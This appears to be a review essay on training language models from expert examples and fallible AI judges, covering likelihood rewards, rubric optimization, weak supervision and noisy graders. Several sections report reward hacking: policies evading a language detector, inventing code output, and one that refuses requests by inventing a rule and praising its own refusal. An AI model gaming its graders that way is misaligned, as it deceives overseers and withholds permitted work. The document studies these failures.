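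All nine results come from checkable tasks, and the method depends on the tasks being checkable. Whenever the expert is right, checking that a final answer matches the expert's is the same as using an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier. If the code required a match with the doctor's reply to the patient on warfarin, it would put every policy reply in the bad set, and the critic could go back to recognizing the doctor's style. A judge could decide whether two replies agree in substance, but the reward would then depend on a judge again.

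### The probability of the expert's answer

Another approach does without a critic. Good reasoning about the patient should make the doctor's actual reply less surprising, so the policy's own probability for that reply can serve as the reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions of the idea. The version that worked most widely runs as follows:

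1. The policy reads a prompt $x$ and writes some reasoning $z$.
2. The training code places the expert's answer $y^*$ after the reasoning and computes the probability that the policy gives to it. The policy doesn't have to write an answer.
3. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, $R = \log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$.
4. The code subtracts the average reward of the other reasoning samples for the same prompt, and the update reinforces the samples that did better.

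An ordinary reward doesn't contain the policy's parameters, but this one does. By the product rule, the gradient of its average therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[R\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\underbrace{\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}_{\text{RL on the reasoning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)}_{\text{SFT on the answer}}\Big]$$

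The second term is the SFT gradient for the expert's answer, except that the answer now follows the policy's own reasoning. The method therefore mixes SFT and RL in a single stage, and the SFT part keeps its full weight throughout. If the policy stops reasoning, the first term has nothing left to train, and only SFT remains.

An earlier method, VeriFree, leaves out the logarithm and uses the probability itself. On average, this equals a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's answer exactly and 0 for anything else. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem whose answer is "42", but it works poorly for a long reply. Suppose the doctor's reply has 300 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The whole reply then has a probability of about $10^{-90}$. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.55 brings the total to about $10^{-78}$, which is still effectively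 zero, while the log-probability rises by about 29. The SFT term doesn't solve this, because without the logarithm both terms of the gradient are multiplied by the answer's probability, which causes gradient starvation again, this time for the whole answer rather than a single token.

### Long answers turn it back into SFT

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on four datasets. Two contained mathematics problems with short answers, and the other two contained general instructions and mathematical proofs, which have long answers. On the short-answer datasets, using either the probability of the example answer or its logarithm as the reward worked slightly better than RL with right-or-wrong rewards when the model always chose its most probable token. On the long-answer datasets, the model learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected, but the log-probability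 reward worked about as well as SFT.

That tie is less encouraging than it sounds, because on long answers the RL method largely followed SFT once its reasoning had shrunk. The log-probability reward made the reasoning shorter early in training in every setting. The reasoning grew back in mathematics but stayed very short on long answers. Bonuses for longer reasoning, or a KL penalty, preserved the reasoning but made the results worse.

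Perhaps reasoning first does little to help predict a text that already contains its own reasons. The first sentence of the doctor's reply makes the mentions of warfarin and bleeding in the second fairly predictable. Because the reward is a logarithm, a bad line of reasoning can also lower it a lot. If half the samples raise the log-probability by 5 and half lower it by 10, the policy gets a higher average reward by not reasoning at all.

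Kwiatkowski and colleagues use two measures that favor imitation: how often a model reproduces the reference answer, and the probability it assigns to that answer. Only the second means much for a long text, and a reply that gave the same advice in better words would not score any higher.

The same kind of reward did much worse than SFT in the RARO study, where it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's poetry score only from 54.0 before training to 55.4. The studies used different measures, so their results may not conflict. Cai and colleagues also describe the log-probability as a plain number used to reward the reasoning. If their code left out the SFT term, the policy would have learned to reason toward the expert's poems without learning to write them.

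### Judges that prefer the machine's version

The third approach keeps the judge and uses examples to find where it is wrong. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models then judged the replacements against the originals, reading each pair in both orders.

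The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Rubrics strengthened this preference, and when GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for producing each paper's rubric, the AI-written sections always scored higher. RL against such a judge would push a policy away from the way good authors write.

Li and colleagues count these verdicts as mistakes because they chose the papers for their quality. The human raters in the study compared models' texts with each other, not with the originals, so some of the replacements may have been better. But the judges' reasons are doubtful, because the rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A section therefore scored higher if it retold the whole paper and lower if its author had left things out on purpose.

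### Revising the rubrics until the experts win

To correct the judge, Li and colleagues search for better instructions for writing rubrics:

1. A model follows the current instructions and writes a rubric from the rest of the paper, without access to the missing section.
2. A judge scores the original section and a model's version by that rubric.
3. Another model, the optimizer, reads the instructions, the average gap between the two scores, and the cases in which the original lost. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the original's favor. A length limit keeps it from piling up criteria.
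4. After several rounds, they keep the best instructions and run RL against the rubrics that these produce.
5. They start again with the newly trained policy's text as the opponent, until the search finds no gap.

In a first test, the search used eight papers, with five more held out. The average gap on the held-out papers rose from −4.2 points to a peak of +2.76. The new rubrics rewarded careful selection, concision, and keeping to the section's purpose.

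The game resembles RARO's, but the critic's knowledge is written down where people can read it, so a developer can reject a criterion that merely describes a habit of the experts. The optimizer's prompt specifies gaps due to genuine quality and not "superficial tells", but nothing enforces this. Reassuringly, the revised rubrics favored human sections over GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for well-written papers and by only 0.37 for poorly written ones. If the rubrics merely detected a human author, those two margins should have been closer.

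A good rubric still needs a capable judge. Qwen3.5-27B still ranked the model's text above the human text on average when it judged stories and Wikipedia articles with the revised rubrics. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often fail to change their verdict when the criterion is reversed. Reversing the learned criteria would be a simple way to test whether a judge is applying them.

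### Papers, stories and Wikipedia articles

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on about 2,200 paper sections, 2,300 story continuations or 1,200 sections of highly rated Wikipedia articles. A much larger Qwen model judged the outputs during training, and GPT-5.6 judged them in the tests. They scaled the scores so that the human originals score 10.

| Model | Papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
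|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Best other model | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

For papers, they trained against two successive sets of rubrics, built a third only for testing, and reported the lowest of each model's three scores. On the third set, the trained model improved from 8.4 to 9.6, matching Claude 5.5 Opus. Its narrow lead in the table comes from the first set, which it had trained on.

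The successive sets of rubrics also revealed over-optimization. After one round of training, the policy scored 11.0 on the first set, higher than the human writers' score. On the second set it scored only 7.0, while the untrained model had scored 10.4. A second round of training brought the score on the second set back to 10.4, so repeating the search seems to be necessary. The researchers trained on stories and Wikipedia articles for only one round.

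Training changed the stories' style in ways that no rubric detected. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human authors' stories and 13 in the untrained model's. After training, the model's sentences averaged 27 words, and it wrote about half as many paragraphs as the human authors. Li and colleagues added a second reward, computed by a short program, for matching the human text in features such as sentence length and punctuation. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Examples can thus supply a verifiable reward for style even when there is no answer key for quality.

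Li and colleagues partly blame the weak Wikipedia result on the training judge, which may be too poor a grader for this task. The model's limited knowledge may matter as much. It had the surrounding text when continuing a story or filling a gap in a paper, but here it had only the article's title and the section's heading. A rubric can reward accurate detail without supplying it. Claude 4.5 Haiku, another small model, scored only 2.9.

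If missing facts are the problem, SFT on encyclopedia articles might help more than RL. The main experiments don't include an SFT model trained on the same texts in any of the three fields, so they can't show whether using the examples for rubrics works better than training the model to imitate them.

### Thirty-eight judgments

In two small blind tests, people preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's, by 16 to 2 for paper sections and 19 to 1 for stories. When Meta first announced the work in September 2026, its researcher Jason Weston wrote that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reported his statement and pointed out how few judgments supported the word "solved".

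The margins are too wide to be luck. The bigger concern is that the raters were the study's own authors. For the papers, they read sections written for their own work, so they were well qualified but not disinterested. They had also spent months thinking about the faults that the rubrics penalize, such as introductions that retell the whole paper, and would notice them sooner than other readers.

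The baseline was also weak. Beating an untrained model shows that RL against the revised rubrics improved the writing. It doesn't show that revising the rubrics helped, because nobody read the output of a model trained against the ordinary rubrics, which had scored the machine's version higher every time.

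## What changes when the judge or the examples are unreliable?

If the demonstrations are poor but the judgments are sound, preference training can fix some of the errors the model learned during SFT. If both are poor, the best evidence favors using the judgments to clean up the demonstrations and then repeating SFT. RL can also work with a judge that is often wrong, as long as the policy can't learn to cause the errors.

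Two studies seem to disagree about how much unreliable supervision matters. One found preference training almost useless under weak supervision, while the other found that models trained with cheap, error-prone judges did about as well as those trained with expensive ones.

### Supervisors weaker than the model they train

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when a task is too hard for the people supervising it. Because nobody can score such a task reliably, they used easier tasks and degraded the supervision. Two of these, school mathematics and writing SQL database queries, have checkable answers. The third was following instructions while refusing unsafe ones, and GPT-4o judged the replies by comparing them with reference answers.

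A small model supplied all the supervision for a larger one:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct answers to half of the prompts, then have it write demonstrations for the other half.
2. Train a copy of the small model to choose the better of two answers. Its training pairs set a correct answer against one from a partly trained version of the small model.
3. Run SFT on the larger model with the small model's demonstrations.
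4. Have the larger model write several answers per prompt, let the small model choose between them, and run DPO on its choices. Repeat with fresh answers.

The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the models they trained had 7 or 70 billion. After SFT, the larger model beat its supervisor in all four pairings tested, presumably because it had learned more in pretraining than the demonstrations contained. But it also learned some of the supervisor's mistakes, and it performed well below the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

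DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse, although it should have closed some of that gap. The bad demonstrations alone didn't cause this failure, because DPO did improve the same flawed SFT model when Ye and colleagues replaced the small model's choices with correct ones.

### Why no KL penalty was right

The best strength for DPO's KL penalty, $\beta$, depended on the quality of the comparisons. A weaker penalty gave better results when the comparisons were correct. When they came from the small model, a weak penalty led to over-optimization, and only a narrow range of strong penalties gave any improvement. But a strong penalty also keeps the policy close to a model that has learned the supervisor's errors.

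A lower $\beta$ gives the judge more influence over the policy, whether the judge is right or wrong. Suppose bad demonstrations have taught a policy that 90% of its replies should tell the patient on warfarin to rest and 10% should tell the patient to go to hospital. If the judge correctly scores the hospital reply one point higher, the formula for the best policy raises that reply's share to only 13% with $\beta = 3$, but to 76% with $\beta = 0.3$. If the judge wrongly scores it one point lower, the share falls to 7% with $\beta = 3$ and to 0.4% with $\beta = 0.3$.

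### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues propose iterative label refinement, which uses the same kind of comparisons to change the data instead of the policy:

1. Split the demonstrations into halves and fine-tune one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't see, because on its own half it would tend to repeat the errors it had learned.
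3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lose, starting with the most confident verdicts and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the revised dataset, then repeat from the first step.

Each round starts again from the pretrained model, so the policy doesn't inherit the previous one's errors and needs no penalty to stay near it. The table shows accuracy in mathematics, with the 2-billion-parameter model supervising the 7-billion one:

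| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO with a loss for randomly flipped choices (cDPO) | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| DPO on new answers against old demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Refinement beat DPO in all four pairings, although the gains were modest. The third row suggests that its advantage didn't come from comparing different answers, since performance still declined when DPO used that kind of pair. The comparisons were also necessary, because the models got worse when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without the supervisor's comparisons.

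They argue that the data will improve as long as the supervisor chooses the better answer more than half the time, but this holds only if the new answers would fix at least as many demonstrations as they would spoil. If the new answers would fix a share $a$ of the demonstrations and spoil a share $b$, and the supervisor is right with probability $q$, the share of correct demonstrations changes by $qa - (1-q)b$. When $b$ is twice $a$, the supervisor must be right more than two thirds of the time for the data to improve. Refinement should slow down as the demonstrations improve, because fewer are left to fix.

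A smaller experiment used hurried online workers as supervisors. They wrote replies to 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and had at most a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, which is a machine-learning method, described a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker replaced this reply with the model's explanation of the method.

Over two rounds, refinement improved the model faster than DPO. With DPO, the model improved slowly under a strong penalty and leveled off under a weak one. The results resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons, probably because people can choose between two explanations in a minute much more easily than they can write one. GPT-4o scored this test, and language models often favor machine-written text, so the scores may overstate the benefit of replacing human replies.

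### Cheap judges with expert rubrics

Plesner and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about RL. They screened 52 language models as rubric judges and chose 12 of widely varying accuracy. They used these judges to train Qwen3 models with GRPO on 3,600 medical prompts from HealthBench and on smaller sets of legal and financial prompts from the PRBench benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the trained policies and also provided the reference verdicts for measuring each judge's accuracy.

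These are the results for half of the judges on difficult medical cases, with scores out of 100:

| Judge in training | Agreement with reference verdicts | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34 | 31 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29 | 22 | 19 |
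| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21 | 12 | 3 |

Gemma 4 26B's verdicts differed from the references about a fifth of the time, yet the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with it as the judge scored within one point of the best available, on average across all three subjects. Grading 1,000 medical replies cost 45 cents with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Rubrics help because errors on separate criteria partly cancel out. Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong 20% of the time, independently, and scores two replies that meet eight and four of 12 equally weighted criteria. The expected scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The judge will score the better reply higher about 84% of the time, lower about 7% of the time, and the same otherwise.

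The results are less encouraging for smaller models. Only three of the 11 judges tested with the 1.7-billion-parameter model raised its score on a mix of difficult and ordinary medical cases, and seven lowered it. Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions, so some of the differences between judges may be due to chance.

Two judges also caused training to fail. With LFM2 as the judge, the smallest policy's replies shrank from about 800 tokens to one. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, policies of all three sizes ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain this, and the judge's agreement rate didn't predict it.

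### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

An overall error rate is most informative when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain why with a right-or-wrong reward. Let $r^*$ be the correct reward and $\tilde r$ the one the judge gives. If the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, then

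$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes $\rho^+$. The remaining signal is the true one multiplied by $J$. With both error rates at 20%, $J$ is 0.6, so the policy should still improve, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero the policy learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative it gets worse.

The rates reported by Plesner and colleagues imply a $J$ of about 0.08 for LFM2, which fits its poor results. But Gemma 4 26B was one of the best judges and Qwen3-8B was the worst, even though their $J$ values are similar, at about 0.58 and 0.55, so something other than the amount of error must explain the difference in their results.

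In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed how much the kind of error can matter. They trained two base models on addition and subtraction and introduced controlled errors into a correct checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Wrongly rejecting a common answer format had the same effect, because the policies learned to avoid that format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only slowed training, since one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to evade the language detector.

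Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with the correct checker, but only 64.3% when the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python" instead. "Certainly" fitted easily into otherwise sound reasoning, whereas "python" led the policy to write code and invent the code's output.

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how often such a trigger appears at the start and from its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. Rewarding a common trigger tends to stall improvement if its conditional advantage is positive, and destroys improvement if it is negative. A lower error rate can do more damage. Accepting answers that were either slightly too high or slightly too low caused a plateau, but accepting only those on one side was more harmful,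 even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at first.

By analogy, if a judge scoring medical replies overrates polite openings, the harm might be limited, but if it overrates confident reassurance, the model could learn to give dangerous advice.

Using the correct checker in one step out of ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. On a task graded by a judge, the nearest equivalent would be having experts grade some of the batches.

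### Over-optimization in longer runs

While *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* planted its errors, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows policies finding errors on their own on open-ended requests. The second paper treats GPT-OSS-120B as the source of true preferences, trains smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and then trains policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

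Every policy over-optimized when the judge gave a score without reasoning first. The training judge's scores rose almost to the maximum while the scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics prevented it, although the judge still gave one overall score when it had a rubric.

A second judge can miss the same exploit as the first. Training with judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that GPT-OSS-120B also scored highly, but one of these policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it, and praise its own refusal. The same strategy worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

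This makes the rubric experiments less reassuring, because language models did all the final grading. Those runs also lasted only about 100 steps on the medical prompts and 50 on the others, while the policies trained with reasoning judges began to improve rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. On the legal and financial prompts, replies had already grown from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the maximum allowed, whichever judge scored them. Plesner and colleagues didn't test whether the extra length was useful.

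### Why the two studies disagree

The kind of error probably explains part of the disagreement. Ye and colleagues tried three DPO losses meant to be more robust to noisy preferences, and none performed nearly as well as refinement. They note that their supervisor's errors were systematic. But judges using rubrics also make systematic errors, so if the kind of error matters, policies must have found few they could exploit in a short run. An exploit has to work on many separate criteria to raise a rubric score much, whereas a single feature can change an overall choice.

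The contrast between online RL and DPO explains less than it seems to, because Ye and colleagues drew fresh answers from the policy in every round, which made their DPO partly on-policy. The over-optimizing policies in the previous experiments were trained with GRPO. However, DPO discards how much better one answer was than the other, which a rubric score records. Nobody has run GRPO with the small supervisors or DPO with the rubric judges, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a separate reward model with RL.

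The starting model matters too. Plesner and colleagues started from Qwen3 models that had been through their developer's own training, while the policies in the other study had just learned their supervisor's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that tolerance for noise also varies between model families. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% in mathematics with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. But DPO improved the flawed SFT model when the comparisons were correct, so a poor starting model can't be the whole explanation.

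I would give most weight to what the supervisor knew.

The small models were weaker at mathematics than the models they supervised and had no reference material. Most of the rubric judges were larger than the policies they trained, and all of them were given criteria written by experts. Such a judge can still misread a reply about warfarin, but it doesn't have to supply the fact that bleeding is the danger, because the criteria can include it.

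If that is right, RL is worth more effort when someone competent has written down what to look for, even if a mediocre judge does the checking. When the supervisor knows less than the model, comparisons are better used to repair demonstrations.

### A few good labels or many weak ones

A developer can also buy better supervision, but then usually gets less of it. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on yes-or-no questions with known answers. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak label, from a model with half a billion parameters, costs 10 cents. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the weak labels, then on the correct ones.

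The best split depended on the budget:

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, 90% of the labels are weak, but they account for only about half of the cost. The model learns roughly what the task is from the weak labels, and training on the correct labels then fixes some of their errors. Weak labels no longer help once a developer can afford enough correct ones for training to converge.

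Larger models need fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B but were not always enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. Label quality mattered a lot in fine-tuning but hardly at all for examples in the prompt.

Both stages here are SFT, and a yes-or-no label is much simpler than an essay. The result is therefore more relevant to training a judge, which also decides whether a criterion holds, than to training a policy to write. Doing without labels isn't yet a safe alternative. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that label-free methods often picked up a conspicuous feature, such as a statement's political leaning, instead of its truth.

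### Training the judge with SFT, RL or both

de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, compared ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge biomedical answers. They took benchmarks with known answers and damaged those answers by set rules, for example by changing a patient's weight in a kidney-function formula. The less damaged answer in each pair is the correct choice, so the judge's own reward is verifiable even though a judge's later use may not be.

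For SFT, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 48,000 judgments with reasoning, all of which passed a check against the known answers. For RL, the model judged about 27,000 pairs and earned 1 for each correct choice. The structured tasks in the table are extracting details of clinical trials and filling in medical formulas:

| Training | Structured tasks | Exam questions | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
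| None | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| SFT | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| RL | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| SFT, then RL | 84% | 78% | 81% |

SFT followed by RL performed best overall, gave the most consistent verdicts across repeated attempts, and had the smallest share of errors caused by unreadable output. But RL helped only on the structured tasks and slightly lowered accuracy on exam questions.

Oddly, RL alone made the judge worse at what it was rewarded for. de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the model needs some knowledge of the field before RL, but poor RL settings could also explain the decline. They tested only one model, because their Qwen runs produced too many unreadable verdicts. The model trained with the combined recipe also learned from Claude's reasoning, which the RL-only model did not, and nobody tried SFT after RL.

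The experiments with GPT-OSS-120B support the same conclusion. Judges with 8 billion parameters scored 89.3 for agreement with GPT-OSS-120B when trained with SFT on its reasoning and then RL, and 86.0 when trained with RL alone. For judges with 4 billion parameters, the scores were 85.9 and 85.1. The RL stage mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed verdicts from 5–10% to under 1%.

The difference was much larger when these judges were used to train a policy. Policies trained against the RL-only judges over-optimized, while those trained against the other judges kept scoring higher when GPT-OSS-120B graded them, partly through the invented rules described above. Measuring agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't reveal this difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 on agreement, higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but training against it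 still led to over-optimization.

Both studies used demonstrations that contained reasoning. *MENLO*, which found little benefit from SFT before RL, used verdicts without reasoning. SFT before RL seems to help both judges and policies mainly when it teaches the reasoning that RL will later reinforce.

### Improving the rubric instead

A developer can also improve a judge without training it. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a careless rubric can be worse than none. Without a rubric, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers in 55.6% of the difficult comparisons in JudgeBench, but it did so in only 42.9% when given rubrics that a model had written from the prompt alone.

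Their method gives the rubric writer eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, the method splits it into narrower ones. It then drops criteria that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's, removes duplicates, and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other. With these rubrics, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3%.

The reweighting matters because overlapping criteria repeat each other's mistakes. Under their assumptions, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

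$$\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right)$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how well each criterion points to the better answer, and $\Sigma$ records how the criteria's errors vary together. If ten equally good criteria have errors with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only $10/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more judges runs into the same limit. One study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that nine leading models carried only about two independent votes.

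When used as the reward for RL on everyday chat requests, the refined rubrics increased reward much more than earlier rubric methods did. The policy was optimizing that reward, so the better scores on HealthBench-Hard are stronger evidence. However, the filter assumes that the stronger model's answer is better on every criterion, so it could discard a criterion that penalizes a fault more common in strong models, such as padding.
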